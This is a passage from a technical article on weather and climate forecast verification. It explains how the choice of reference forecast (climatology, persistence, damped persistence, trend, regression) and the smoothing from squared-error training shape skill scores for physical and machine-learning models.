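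WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* puts the threshold at "approximately 0.5". The threshold is slightly below 0.5 because the standard leaves each year's own observation out of the climatology, which makes the reference easier to beat. It is about 0.43 with 15 years of hindcasts and about 0.46 with 30.

A correlation map and a skill map of the same model can therefore rank sites differently. Suppose one site matches the first row of the table and another matches the last. The first site has the higher correlation (0.6 against 0.4), but its skill is negative (−0.13), while the second site has modestly positive skill (0.16). Both maps are correct, because the correlation map shows where the forecasts contain information and the skill map shows where a user could use them without correction.

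Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, describe the squared correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill. In a small sample of one- to ten-day forecasts from an American weather model, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill after about four days, mainly because of conditional bias. The model still produced highs and lows of realistic strength when it could no longer put them in the right places.

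Favouring low amplitude can be a serious drawback when the aim is to find a realistic model. Gómez, Barboza and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models*, tested the score on artificial data with known correlations, amplitudes and biases. The score identified the data with the right variability only when the correlation was high and positive. Under Murphy's formula, at a correlation of 0.3, one of the values they used, an unbiased model with a tenth of the observed variability scores 0.05, while one with the correct variability scores −0.40. Gómez and colleagues wanted climate models that reproduce the rainfall and temperature of Central America, so they chose a different measure that penalises any departure from the observed variability.

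### Repairing a negative score by rescaling

If the correlation is positive, a linear correction can remove both kinds of bias:

rescaled forecast = mean_x + b × (f − mean_f), where b = r × s_x/s_f

This correction moves the forecasts to the observed mean and multiplies their departures from it by b. In the fourth row of the table, b is 0.4, so a forecast of 5 °C above average becomes 2 °C above average, and the score rises from −0.20 to 0.16. The correlation stays the same because rescaling adds no information about the weather. If r is zero, the correction turns every forecast into climatology, and the score cannot rise above zero.

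Negative skill at a point on the map may thus mean that the model's forecasts contain no useful information there, or that they need a simple correction. The WMO standard requires centres to report the quantities used to calculate all three terms at each grid point, partly so that regional and local forecasters can make such corrections.

The analyst must estimate b and the two means from dates outside the test period. Otherwise each site will score exactly r², which cannot be negative, so the map will show no failures even if the forecasts are random numbers. With 15 independent years and normally distributed forecasts unrelated to the weather, r² averages 1/14, or about 0.07.

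Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, call this kind of advantage artificial skill. They studied corrections for mean bias in forecasts of El Niño and La Niña. They call a correction "unfair" if it uses observations from after the forecast began, which no real forecaster could have. Leaving out only the period around each forecast does not solve the problem, because later years still contribute to the correction.

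One study estimated corrections from 1982–1998 and tested the forecasts on later years. At a lead time of three months, some physical climate models were about as good as a simple linear regression and the others were slightly worse. This deficit disappeared when the corrections were estimated from the test period. Rescaling also needs separate data for estimation and testing, since it estimates one more number from the data.

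Rescaling usually adds less skill than the formula implies when the correction is estimated only from earlier years. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and 15 earlier years are used to estimate the correction and the climatology. If the data are normally distributed and the climate is stable, the expected MSPE is about 0.97 times the variance of the observations for the rescaled forecast and 1.07 times for climatology. The skill is therefore about 0.09, compared with a potential of 0.16. Pooling several neighbouring grid cells to estimate b can reduce the loss if the cells have similar errors.

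### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

Shrinking a forecast towards the average is one case of a general rule. Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature has a probability distribution with mean μ and variance v. The expected squared error of a forecast c is

v + (μ − c)²

The best forecast is therefore the conditional mean μ, the average of all the outcomes that are still possible. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) reports that the median is best for absolute error.

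A map of the conditional mean can show a weather pattern that never occurs. For example, if a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on just one of ten grid cells, each equally likely, the conditional mean is 1 mm in every cell.

| Forecast | Expected squared error, summed over cells |
|---|---|
| 10 mm in one chosen cell | 180 |
| No rain anywhere | 100 |
| 1 mm in every cell | 90 |

The first forecast is the only one with a realistic storm, and it has the worst score. Nine times out of ten it puts the storm in the wrong cell, which adds a penalty of 100 for the rain it missed and another 100 for the rain it wrongly predicted. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with no storm is penalized only for the missed rain. The forecast of drizzle everywhere scores best, although it is certain to be wrong in every cell.

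The penalty for misplacing a storm doesn't depend on the distance. A storm forecast one cell away from its true position scores as badly as one forecast nine cells away, though most people would find the first far more useful.

### Smoothing in machine-learning weather models

Physical models calculate the motion of the atmosphere and tend to produce storms of realistic strength even when their positions are uncertain. Training a machine-learning model to minimise squared error directly favours blurring these storms.

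Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, split the squared error of a weather map into contributions from patterns of different wavelengths. They found that the error at each wavelength is lowest when the ratio of forecast amplitude to observed amplitude equals the correlation, as in Murphy's amplitude term. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially at long lead times, so training to minimize squared error weakens them most. In a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, the amplitude of temperature patterns about 400 km across closely followed their correlation with the observed patterns as training went on.

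The full GraphCast model has a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 28 km at the equator, but its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy (squared amplitude) in patterns with a wavelength of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter wavelengths. Subich and colleagues trained the model further with a loss function that penalises wrong amplitudes and weak correlations separately. They report that this improved the effective resolution, the smallest scale at which the forecasts behave realistically, from 1,250 km to 160 km. However, the two distances rest on different criteria, since the first marks where the original model had too little energy and the second where the retrained model began to have too much.

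The change affected the predicted intensity of storms. Both versions predicted Hurricane Ian's position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. For tropical cyclones in summer 2022, the two versions had equivalent position errors, but the original underestimated intensity by an amount that grew with lead time.

Other models show similar smoothing. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates and found that every design trained on mean squared error lost fine-scale energy. The effect can appear within hours. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), a model's predicted satellite images of clouds became smoother between one and three hours ahead, with significant smoothing at scales below 100 km.

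Machine-learning models do not all err in this direction. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) compared wind energy at the 500 hPa level. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lost fine-scale energy in five- and ten-day forecasts, but FuXi produced too much, perhaps as artificial noise. NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with a physical core, stayed stable, as did ECMWF's physical model.

Two weather services have tested how smoothing affects the scores. In the first study, *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) used an experimental model from the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, with a grid spacing of 1.5 km over the UK. They trained one version on squared error and another on a loss that compares patterns by size, position and orientation, then checked both against surface observations for 2023.

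The version trained on squared error generally had a slightly lower root-mean-square error at individual points, particularly for precipitation. The other version produced sharper rainfall and generally did better on a score that uses a neighbourhood of 3 × 3, 7 × 7 or 11 × 11 grid points around each station, most clearly for wind. The blurrier version trained on squared error would therefore tend to look better on a skill map based on MSPE. Both versions underestimated the most intense rainfall.

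The German weather service faced a similar choice when it developed AICON, a global model it has used operationally since 2 March 2026. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version with a 52 km grid, trained to minimise squared error over a full day of successive three-hour forecasts. In June 2025 this version had a lower root-mean-square error than the service's physical model for most variables above the surface in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. However, training over a full day of forecasts had weakened features smaller than 1,000 km, so the service trained the operational 13 km version on single three-hour steps.

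That version was better than the physical model for most surface variables in the first few days and worse for surface pressure after about two days. It is impossible to say how much skill the service gave up for the extra detail, because the grid spacings differ and the early version has only one month of results.

### Matching the score to the purpose

A smooth forecast can be the best one for some users. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, points out that forecasters who know the scoring function in advance can issue the forecast with the lowest expected loss. If a user's losses grow with the square of the error, that forecast is the conditional mean, and adding realistic detail where the forecast is uncertain would make the user worse off. An electricity company whose costs rise this way with errors in forecast temperature should prefer the smooth map.

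This reply holds only for users with that kind of loss. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know how strong the hurricane could be, and an average over many possible tracks will understate it. They need probabilities or a set of realistic forecasts, and a score designed to evaluate them.

Smoothing also complicates comparisons between models. In the table of correlations above, two forecasts had a correlation of 0.6, but one scored 0.36 instead of 0.20 only because its amplitude was smaller. A machine-learning model could beat a physical model in the same way without predicting the weather any better. One remedy is to smooth or rescale both models' forecasts, using corrections from earlier data, before comparing them. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers did this kind of check to show that its advantage did not come from blurring alone.

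Solar power forecasts are a good test of how much the choice of error measure affects the score. In *Potential root mean square error skill score*, Mayer and Yang (2024) used 32,400 sets of day-ahead forecasts for photovoltaic plants, each covering a year at 15-minute intervals. No set had both the lowest mean squared error and the lowest mean absolute error. They compared the best set on each measure, using root-mean-square skill against an optimal mixture of climatology and persistence.

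| Forecasts chosen for the lowest | Actual root-mean-square skill | Potential root-mean-square skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 36.13% | 36.42% |
| Mean absolute error | 33.65% | 36.07% |

The actual score separates the two sets by about 2.5 percentage points. Mayer and Yang consider this significant, since the worst of all the sets still scored 27.26%. The potential score is what a set would achieve after the best linear rescaling:

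potential root-mean-square skill = 1 − √((1 − r²)/(1 − γ²))

Here γ is the correlation between observations separated by the forecast's lead time. On this measure the gap shrinks to 0.35 points. Most of the first set's apparent superiority therefore came from calibration, and the two sets contained almost the same information about the next day's sunshine.

Mayer and Yang recommend the potential score for forecasts designed to minimise something other than squared error. It works well for comparing methods, but it does not measure bias, and some badly biased forecasts in their study had high potential scores. It also assumes that the analyst knows the best correction exactly, which is a mild assumption with a year of 15-minute data but a very optimistic one with 15 seasonal forecasts at a grid point. A map for people who will use the forecasts as issued should show the actual score.

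## Climatology and persistence as reference forecasts

A persistence forecast here assumes that the latest anomaly, or departure from climatology, continues unchanged. Whether climatology or persistence is harder to beat depends on how long anomalies last, and a model can have positive skill against one and negative skill against the other. Mayer and Yang use an optimal mixture of climatology and persistence as their reference, which is harder to beat than either alone.

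### The errors of climatology and persistence

Let x be the latest observed anomaly and y the anomaly on the forecast's target date. Assume the series is stationary, meaning that its average, its variance v and the correlation between values a given time apart do not change over the years. Let q be the correlation between x and y, called the lagged correlation or autocorrelation.

Climatology forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its error is as large as the anomaly itself:

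MSPE_clim = v

Persistence forecasts x, so its error is x − y. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is qv:

MSPE_pers = v + v − 2qv = 2(1 − q)v

Persistence and climatology perform equally well when q is 0.5, and persistence is better only when q is greater. Murphy's formula gives the same threshold, because persistence is unbiased and has the observed amplitude, so it scores 2q − 1 against climatology.

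If q is zero, persistence has twice the MSPE of climatology, because it adds an irrelevant anomaly to the one it fails to predict. Its root-mean-square error is then √2, or 1.41, times that of climatology. An ECMWF forecasting guide (2015) gives this as the level at which persistence errors stop growing. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) counts a forecast as useful only if its root-mean-square error is lower than that of both references.

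Drought forecasts are a good test of the formula. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, predicted a drought index for the eight divisions of Bangladesh. The index adds up rainfall minus potential evaporation over the previous 3, 6 or 12 months and compares the total with the normal value for the time of year. Successive values of the 12-month index share eleven months of weather, so they are bound to be similar.

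| Months in the index | Correlation q between successive months | Expected score of persistence, 2q − 1 | Actual score, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.315 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.565 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.850 |

The scores are Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies for forecasts one month ahead. The best of five machine-learning models scored 0.872 for the 12-month index, which is high, but persistence scored 0.850. The model's skill against persistence was only about 0.15, with a 95% interval that included zero.

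### Damped persistence

Climatology ignores the latest anomaly and persistence trusts it completely. Damped persistence multiplies it by a number a, usually between 0 and 1. The MSPE is

a²v + v − 2aqv = (1 − q²)v + (a − q)²v

The second term disappears when a equals q, which leaves

MSPE_damped = (1 − q²)v

The best forecast is therefore the latest anomaly multiplied by its lagged correlation. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) writes the same forecast as a weighted average, with weight q on the latest observation and 1 − q on the long-term mean.

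Damped persistence is never worse than either of the simpler references, because its MSPE is lower than climatology's by q²v and lower than persistence's by (1 − q)²v, and neither amount can be negative. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest when q is 0.5, where climatology and persistence tie and damped persistence has an MSPE 25% lower.

Damping improves persistence only slightly when anomalies change little over the lead time. *Too Rare to Learn* (2026) reports a damping factor of 0.97 for one-day forecasts of the Bay of Bengal. Damping reduced the root-mean-square error of persistence by about 1%, while climatology's error was nearly four times as large.

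Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, compared skill scores against all three references. Meteorologists had by then known for more than 30 years when climatology or persistence was the better reference, and that their combination was better than either. They also generally agreed that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. Murphy was surprised that these results had so little effect on practice. One possible reason is that the combination gives the lowest skill scores. Voyant and colleagues also recommend using the most accurate naive reference, and advise forecasters to test all the available options on their own data.

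The proof assumes, however, that the analyst knows q. Estimating q from n earlier cases adds roughly (1 − q²)v/n to the MSPE, so with 15 years of seasonal data, damped persistence will tend to do worse than climatology if the true correlation is below about 0.25.

### How the reference can change the sign

The next table gives scores for two models at two sites. The variance is 1 at both sites, but anomalies last a long time at the first and fade quickly at the second.

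| | Climatology | Persistence | Damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site with q = 0.8: reference's MSPE | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Skill of a model with an MSPE of 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Site with q = 0.2: reference's MSPE | 1 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Skill of a model with an MSPE of 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

At the first site, the model's score of 0.62 against climatology is misleading, because multiplying the latest anomaly by 0.8 would have scored 0.64. The model therefore adds nothing to what a user could work out from the latest observation. At the second site, the score of 0.44 against persistence also misleads, since climatology would score 0.38 against persistence without any information about the current weather.

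Which model looks better also depends on the reference. The first model easily beats climatology but does much worse than persistence. Only damped persistence is a demanding test at both sites, and it spares the analyst from switching references across a map.

In *HClimRep-Ocean*, Nowak, Koldunov and colleagues (2026) found that the sign of the skill score depended on the reference forecast. They trained a neural network to imitate a physical ocean model and tested it on 329 forecasts from one simulated year. For sea surface temperature 15 days ahead, the network had lower errors than both climatology and ordinary persistence. But its root-mean-square error was higher than that of damped persistence (0.613 °C against 0.532 °C), which gives an MSPE skill score of −0.33 relative to damped persistence.

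The network did much better with ocean currents. The damping factor after 15 days was 0.60 for surface temperature but only 0.13 for surface currents, so the latest anomaly in the currents added little to the reference forecast. At a depth of 2.5 m, the network's root-mean-square error for currents was 18% lower than that of damped persistence. For temperature at 450 m, the network beat climatology at every lead time but did much worse than ordinary persistence, because anomalies at that depth last for months.

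Nowak and colleagues chose the damping rates on the same forecasts they used for testing, which favours the reference. But they used one rate for the whole ocean, and rates fitted to each location would probably have made the reference harder to beat. The network also received no information about the atmosphere after the start of each forecast, so the result for surface temperature is weak evidence about ocean models that receive this information.

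A reference forecast can also use information that the model lacks. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), persistence uses the previous day's river flow, while the neural networks estimate the flow from other data. A negative skill score against persistence could mean that the network is poor or that it lacks a useful measurement.

### Lead time and the disagreement over persistence

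WMO and the UK Met Office's Marion Mittermaier appear to give opposite advice about persistence. The 2007 text of the *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* says that ordinary persistence is "never recommended" as the reference for squared-error scores, because it is too easy to beat. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, calls persistence a harder test of a weather model. An expensive model should demonstrably improve on a forecast that tomorrow will be like today, even if the comparison makes the model look worse.

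Much of the disagreement comes from lead time. Suppose the correlation between daily anomalies is 0.8 from one day to the next and shrinks by the same factor with each further day. With a variance of 1, the errors are:

| Lead time (days) | q | Climatology | Persistence | Damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
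| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.99 |

Persistence is a better reference forecast than climatology for the first three days and a worse one after that. Mittermaier had such short forecasts in mind, but the alternative to persistence was a random forecast rather than climatology. A random draw from the local climate has an MSPE of 2v, so persistence is harder to beat whenever q is positive.

WMO's advice is for much longer forecasts. For a 90-day forecast issued 15 days in advance, WMO defines persistence as the average anomaly over the 90 days before the forecast is issued. If anomalies faded as quickly as in the table, the correlation between the two 90-day averages would be less than 0.001. Persistence would then have twice the MSPE of climatology, and a model that always forecast the climatological average would score 0.5 against it. Slower influences, such as ocean temperatures, can raise the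 correlation, but persistence is the better reference only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

When Ahnaf and Sarkar forecast the 3-month drought index three months ahead, the forecast and the latest observation have no months in common, and the correlation between them is too small to distinguish from zero. A forecast of normal conditions every month should therefore score about 0.5 against persistence. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.439, the highest skill in the study, but detected none of the 119 drought months. Its high score is probably due more to the weak reference than to the model.

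*SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a benchmark for models of El Niño, uses ordinary persistence as the reference at every lead time from 1 to 12 months, on the grounds that a model has no skill if it cannot improve on persistence. Persistence is a sensible reference at one month, since El Niño anomalies last for many months. But beating it is weak evidence of skill at any lead time where q has fallen close to zero, because climatology would then have a root-mean-square skill score of 0.29 against persistence. WMO suggests damped persistence as an optional second reference for the Niño 3.4 region, which would be a better choice here.

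The benchmark has another score for months in which the observed anomaly was larger than one standard deviation. Leaving out the near-normal months puts climatology at a disadvantage. If anomalies are normally distributed, persistence beats climatology in the remaining months once the autocorrelation q exceeds about 0.21, rather than the usual 0.5.

WMO also advises against damped persistence for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, because year-to-year variability there differs considerably between seasons. Suppose seasonal mean temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C in winter and 1 °C in spring, and the correlation between the two seasons is 0.5. The MSPE of a spring forecast is 1 for climatology and 3 for ordinary persistence. Multiplying the winter anomaly by the correlation lowers the MSPE to 1, the same as climatology. Multiplying it by 0.25, which also accounts for the lower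 variability in spring, gives 0.75. The damping factor should therefore be the correlation times the ratio of the target season's standard deviation to the earlier season's, unless the analyst has already divided each season's anomalies by their standard deviation.

Finally, a persistence forecast should carry forward only the anomaly. In *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (2026), persistence carries forward the raw concentration of dissolved nitrogen from one measurement to the next, sometimes from May to October. Climatology's mean absolute error was 26% to 36% lower across 22,736 pairs of measurements at 425 coastal stations. When the usual seasonal change between two dates is d, raw persistence has an MSPE of 2(1 − q)v + d², so it can be much less accurate than climatology even if anomalies persist strongly. Persisting only the anomaly removes the d² term and makes the comparison fairer.

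### Averages for the season, the month and the day

Climatology also has several versions, with different errors. The error of an all-year mean includes the seasonal cycle, which is why simply forecasting each month's mean scored 0.92 against it in the earlier example of January and July temperatures.

A monthly mean has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the normal temperature rises steadily by 5 °C during April, the monthly mean is 2.5 °C too warm on the first day and 2.5 °C too cold on the last. This mismatch adds 5²/12, or 2.1, to its MSPE. If the variance of daily anomalies is 9, a forecast of each day's normal value would have a skill score of 0.19 against the monthly mean.

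An average can also be based on too few values. A separate mean for 10 April from 30 years of data uses only 30 observations, so its sampling error adds v/30 to the MSPE. Smoothing over neighbouring dates reduces this error, but too much smoothing flattens the seasonal cycle. Published smoothing windows include 7 days in *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), 15 days in *Too Rare to Learn* and 31 days in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*. For six-hourly data, *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) uses a separate average for each grid point, day of the year and time of day, because nights are colder than afternoons.

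### Averages from the training period and the test period

A forecaster can calculate climatology from earlier years. If the n earlier values are independent and the climate is stable, the average of those years has a sampling variance of v/n. This adds to the ordinary variation of the new observation:

expected MSPE of the training-period mean = (1 + 1/n)v

The mean of the test period, used in the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, has a lower error:

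expected MSPE of the test-period mean = (1 − 1/n)v

Here n is the number of test cases. The error is below v because the average used to forecast each observation includes that observation. A wet year, for instance, raises the average used to forecast it. With 15 years in each period, the two errors are 1.07v and 0.93v.

The test-period mean also contains information that no forecaster had about unusual conditions. Ahnaf and Sarkar count a month as a drought if the index is −1 or lower, which should happen about 16% of the time. In the 2019–2024 test period, it happened 35% of the time for the 12-month index. Their Nash-Sutcliffe scores use the mean of these dry years as the reference. A forecast of normal conditions from 2019 onwards would have had larger errors, so the same models would have scored higher against it.

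### The leave-one-out mean

WMO's leave-one-out climatology, which omits each year's own observation, is a compromise. Let x̄ be the mean of all n observations. The mean without observation x_i is

m_i = (n x̄ − x_i)/(n − 1)

Subtracting this from x_i gives

x_i − m_i = [n/(n − 1)] × (x_i − x̄)

So leaving out an observation increases its distance from the mean by a factor of n/(n − 1). The sample variance s² is the sum of (x_i − x̄)² divided by n − 1, so the average of (x_i − x̄)² over the n cases is [(n − 1)/n]s². Squaring the factor and multiplying gives

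MSPE_leave-one-out = [n/(n − 1)]² × [(n − 1)/n] s² = [n/(n − 1)] s²

We can check this with the five-day example. The observations are −1, 8, 12, 13 and 18 °C, with a sample variance of 50.5, so the formula gives 5/4 × 50.5 = 63.1. The five leave-one-out means are 12.75, 10.5, 9.5, 9.25 and 8 °C. Their squared errors are 189.1, 6.2, 6.2, 14.1 and 100, which also average 63.1.

| Reference | Reference's MSPE | Skill of the same forecasts |
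|---|---|---|
| Assumed long-term mean of 14 °C | 56.4 | 0.76 |
| Mean of the five test days, 10 °C | 40.4 | 0.66 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 63.1 | 0.78 |

The WMO standard appears to invert the factor in this formula, printing (n − 1)/n times the sample variance, which would be the MSPE of the ordinary test-period mean. This is probably a mistake, because the standard's decomposition of the skill score contains the term (2n − 1)/(n − 1)², which is correct only if the factor is n/(n − 1). With 15 years of data, the printed formula would make the reference's MSPE 13% too low, and a model that should score 0.13 would score zero. Calculating the leave-one-out errors year by year avoids the problem.

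Leaving out one year is enough only if the years are independent. If neighbouring years are correlated, centres should, under the standard, leave out three years and forecast only the middle one. Even then, the average includes later years. A leave-one-out mean is useful when a hindcast is too short to divide into training and test periods. With a long record, an average of earlier years only is more realistic.

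Including the test year in climatology can matter even with a 30-year average. Nowak and colleagues did this, and say it favoured climatology marginally. If each day's average is a plain mean of 30 values, leaving out the test year would raise climatology's root-mean-square error by about 3%. The network's surface temperature forecasts were better than climatology until day 24, and their error was growing so slowly by then that this correction could extend their advantage by about four days.

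### When the climate has a trend

The formulas so far assume a stable climate. If temperature is rising, an average of past years will be too cold, and a model can beat it just by forecasting warmer temperatures.

Suppose the climate warms by b degrees a year and the reference is an average centred L years before the forecast date. The reference is then too cold by bL. This error adds to the year-to-year variance v:

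MSPE_ref = v + (bL)²

(The formula leaves out the sampling error of the average.) If the standard deviation from year to year is 0.5 °C, v is 0.25. With warming of 0.03 °C a year and an average centred 20 years earlier, bL is 0.6 °C and the reference's MSPE is 0.61. A forecast that follows the warming trend exactly, but knows nothing about whether a particular year will be above or below it, has an MSPE of 0.25. Its skill score is

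1 − 0.25/0.61 = 0.59

A second model that also predicts some of the year-to-year variation might have an MSPE of 0.20. It would score 0.67 against the old average, only slightly more than the forecast based on the trend alone. With the trend as the reference, the second model would score 0.20 and the trend-only forecast would score zero.

The rule that persistence needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat climatology also fails when there is a trend. If departures from the trend are independent from year to year, a forecast that repeats last year's temperature has an MSPE of 0.50, compared with 0.61 for climatology. Persistence does better because last year's temperature already includes nearly all the warming.

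Skill that comes from a trend is real. A grid operator who still plans for the winters of the 1980s would be better off with a forecast that includes the warming. But a more recent average could provide the same benefit without a seasonal forecasting model. To find out what the model adds, an analyst should also score it against a reference that follows the trend, estimated only from data available before each forecast.

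### Out-of-date normals in the United States

Climate services publish official averages called normals, traditionally for 30-year periods. Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, worked out how quickly they go out of date. For an average of N years, used τ years after the last of them,

L = (N − 1)/2 + τ

A 30-year normal lags the current climate by 14.5 years when it is completed and by 24.5 years a decade later. In many US climate divisions, the regions used for climate statistics, seasonal temperature or rainfall normals had changed by one to three standard deviations in 30 years.

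The next table converts their estimates of the error into skill scores for a forecast based only on the exact current normal. The estimates include the sampling error and are based on the assumption that departures from the trend are independent from year to year.

| Trend per decade, in standard deviations | Skill against a new 30-year normal | Skill ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
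| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

On a map, this kind of skill would be highest where the trend is strongest compared with year-to-year variation. In the United States at the time, January–March warming was strong in the west and weak in much of the southeast, so a map could have shown high skill in the west even if the model predicted year-to-year changes equally badly in both regions.

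Official US seasonal forecasts were expressed relative to the 1971–2000 normals. Livezey and colleagues attributed virtually all of the forecasts' skill to trends and the El Niño cycle. US forecasters concluded that their forecast for the western United States in the winter of 1997/98 was too cold entirely because it had not allowed for the warming trend.

A simple way to improve the climatology reference is to average over fewer years. For a trend of 0.5 standard deviations per decade, the best length is about 10 years. Switching from a newly completed 30-year normal to a 10-year average would reduce the trend forecast's score from 0.36 to about 0.13. An even shorter average would follow the trend more closely but contain more noise.

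For stronger trends, Livezey and colleagues prefer a "hinge", a line that is flat from 1940 to 1975 and then slopes up or down to fit the data. The older years help fix the starting level, so an unusually warm or cold winter in the mid-1970s has less influence on the slope. In their simulations, the hinge had smaller errors than a straight line fitted to the later years alone. It can work as a reference forecast if the analyst refits it before each forecast using only earlier data. The date of the bend would need checking outside North America, and some US records didn't fit the shape because temperatures rose and then levelled off.

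### A seasonal forecast tested on 2001–2021

Palma, Peraza and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers*, scored a machine-learning model for 2001–2021 against a climatology for 1981–2000. Using separate periods is good practice because it keeps test data out of the reference, but it also puts the midpoint of the reference period 10.5 to 30.5 years before the years being forecast.

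With the warming and variability of the earlier example, a forecast that followed only the trend would have a skill score of 0.62 over those 21 years. Palma and colleagues used root-mean-square error, which would lower the score to 0.39. Their skill maps have a colour scale from 0 to 0.5, so a forecast with no information about individual years could look very good on them.

They were aware of the danger and built the forecast in two parts. A smooth curve, fitted only to earlier years, predicts the trend, and a neural network predicts departures from it. The main temperature maps appear to show skill with the trend removed, since the appendix contains a second set labelled as the same maps without de-trending. The caption of the main maps mentions the two periods but not the de-trending, so a reader could easily assume that the scores included the trend.

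Palma and colleagues conclude that the skill of their temperature forecasts comes mainly from climate change. The skill that remains without it is mostly over the oceans, especially the tropical Pacific. On land it is limited to areas such as northern South America, Australia, and parts of Africa and the United States.

They also compare the model with SEAS5, ECMWF's physical model for seasonal forecasts, and say the model adds value only where it beats both SEAS5 and climatology. Where SEAS5 is worse than climatology, a model could beat SEAS5 just by forecasting the average. For temperature, the model beats both in places that include parts of the United States, northwest Africa and the Arctic. This area is much smaller than the area where it beats climatology.

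## Linear models and other demanding reference forecasts

Palma and colleagues wanted their model to beat both climatology and SEAS5. A model that beats climatology has some predictive information, even if only a trend, and one that beats SEAS5 might be worth using in its place. Neither result shows that a neural network was necessary, because a simple regression on the same data might have done as well.

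### What each reference tests

| Reference forecast | What a positive score suggests |
|---|---|
| Climatology | The forecasts contain usable information about departures from the average |
| Damped persistence | The model improves on letting the latest local anomaly fade |
| Linear model with the same inputs | The model's extra complexity reduces its errors |
| Current operational system | Switching to the new model would reduce errors |

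A score against one of these references is not a substitute for a score against another. Suppose a weather service's current model scores 0.65 against climatology and a proposed replacement scores 0.60. Both are good forecasts, but the replacement's skill against the current model is (0.60 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or −0.14, so the service has no reason to switch on grounds of accuracy.

The reference also affects how far ahead a forecast appears to be useful. In *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) define the relative forecast limit as the first lead time at which a model is no better than its reference. For sea surface temperature, Nowak and colleagues' ocean network had a limit of about 24 days against climatology but less than 15 days against damped persistence.

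### Regression at each site

The simplest linear reference is a separate regression for each site:

forecast anomaly = a + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + … + b_p z_p

The predictors z are quantities that a forecaster knows on the day of issue, such as the latest local anomaly, its change over the past three months or the state of El Niño. The analyst chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error in the training years. Damped persistence is the special case with the latest anomaly as the only predictor.

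More predictors do not always make a stronger reference, because each coefficient adds some estimation error. If the data are normally distributed and the n training years are independent, then

expected MSPE = (1 − R²)v × (n + 1)(n − 2) / [n(n − p − 2)]

Here v is the variance of the observations, and R² is the share of it that the regression would explain if the analyst knew the coefficients exactly. With 30 training years and one predictor that explains 25% of the variance, the expected MSPE is 0.80v. If adding nine more predictors raised R² to 35%, the expected MSPE would rise to 1.04v, slightly worse than climatology at 1.03v.

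A regression with too many predictors is an easy reference to beat. To keep the reference strong, the analyst can choose the number of predictors by cross-validation within the training years, or use ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

### ENSO-CLIPER

Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a regression of this kind as a control for El Niño forecasts, similar to one that hurricane forecasters already compared their models with. They called it an optimal "no-skill" forecast and proposed that a model should count as skilful only if it was significantly better than this forecast.

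They thought persistence was too easy to beat. In September 1987 the eastern Pacific was 2.03 °C warmer than average, and by January 1988 the anomaly had fallen to 0.75 °C. A persistence forecast from January would have stayed at 0.75 °C while the ocean moved into a strong La Niña. Any model that predicted a return to normal would have beaten it, but so would a forecaster who just extended the recent decline.

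ENSO-CLIPER chooses from 14 candidate predictors. Six are the latest averages and trends of the Niño 3.4 index over one, three and five months. The other eight are three-month averages and trends for three other ocean regions and an air pressure index. Knaff and Landsea searched all the combinations and kept a predictor only if it was statistically significant at the 95% level and explained at least another 2.5% of the variance. They fitted separate equations for each starting month, because anomalies last longer at some times of year than at others. If no predictor qualified, the forecast was climatology.

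For forecasts issued on 1 January, two of the equations are:

January–March anomaly = 0.065 + 0.693 × (December anomaly)

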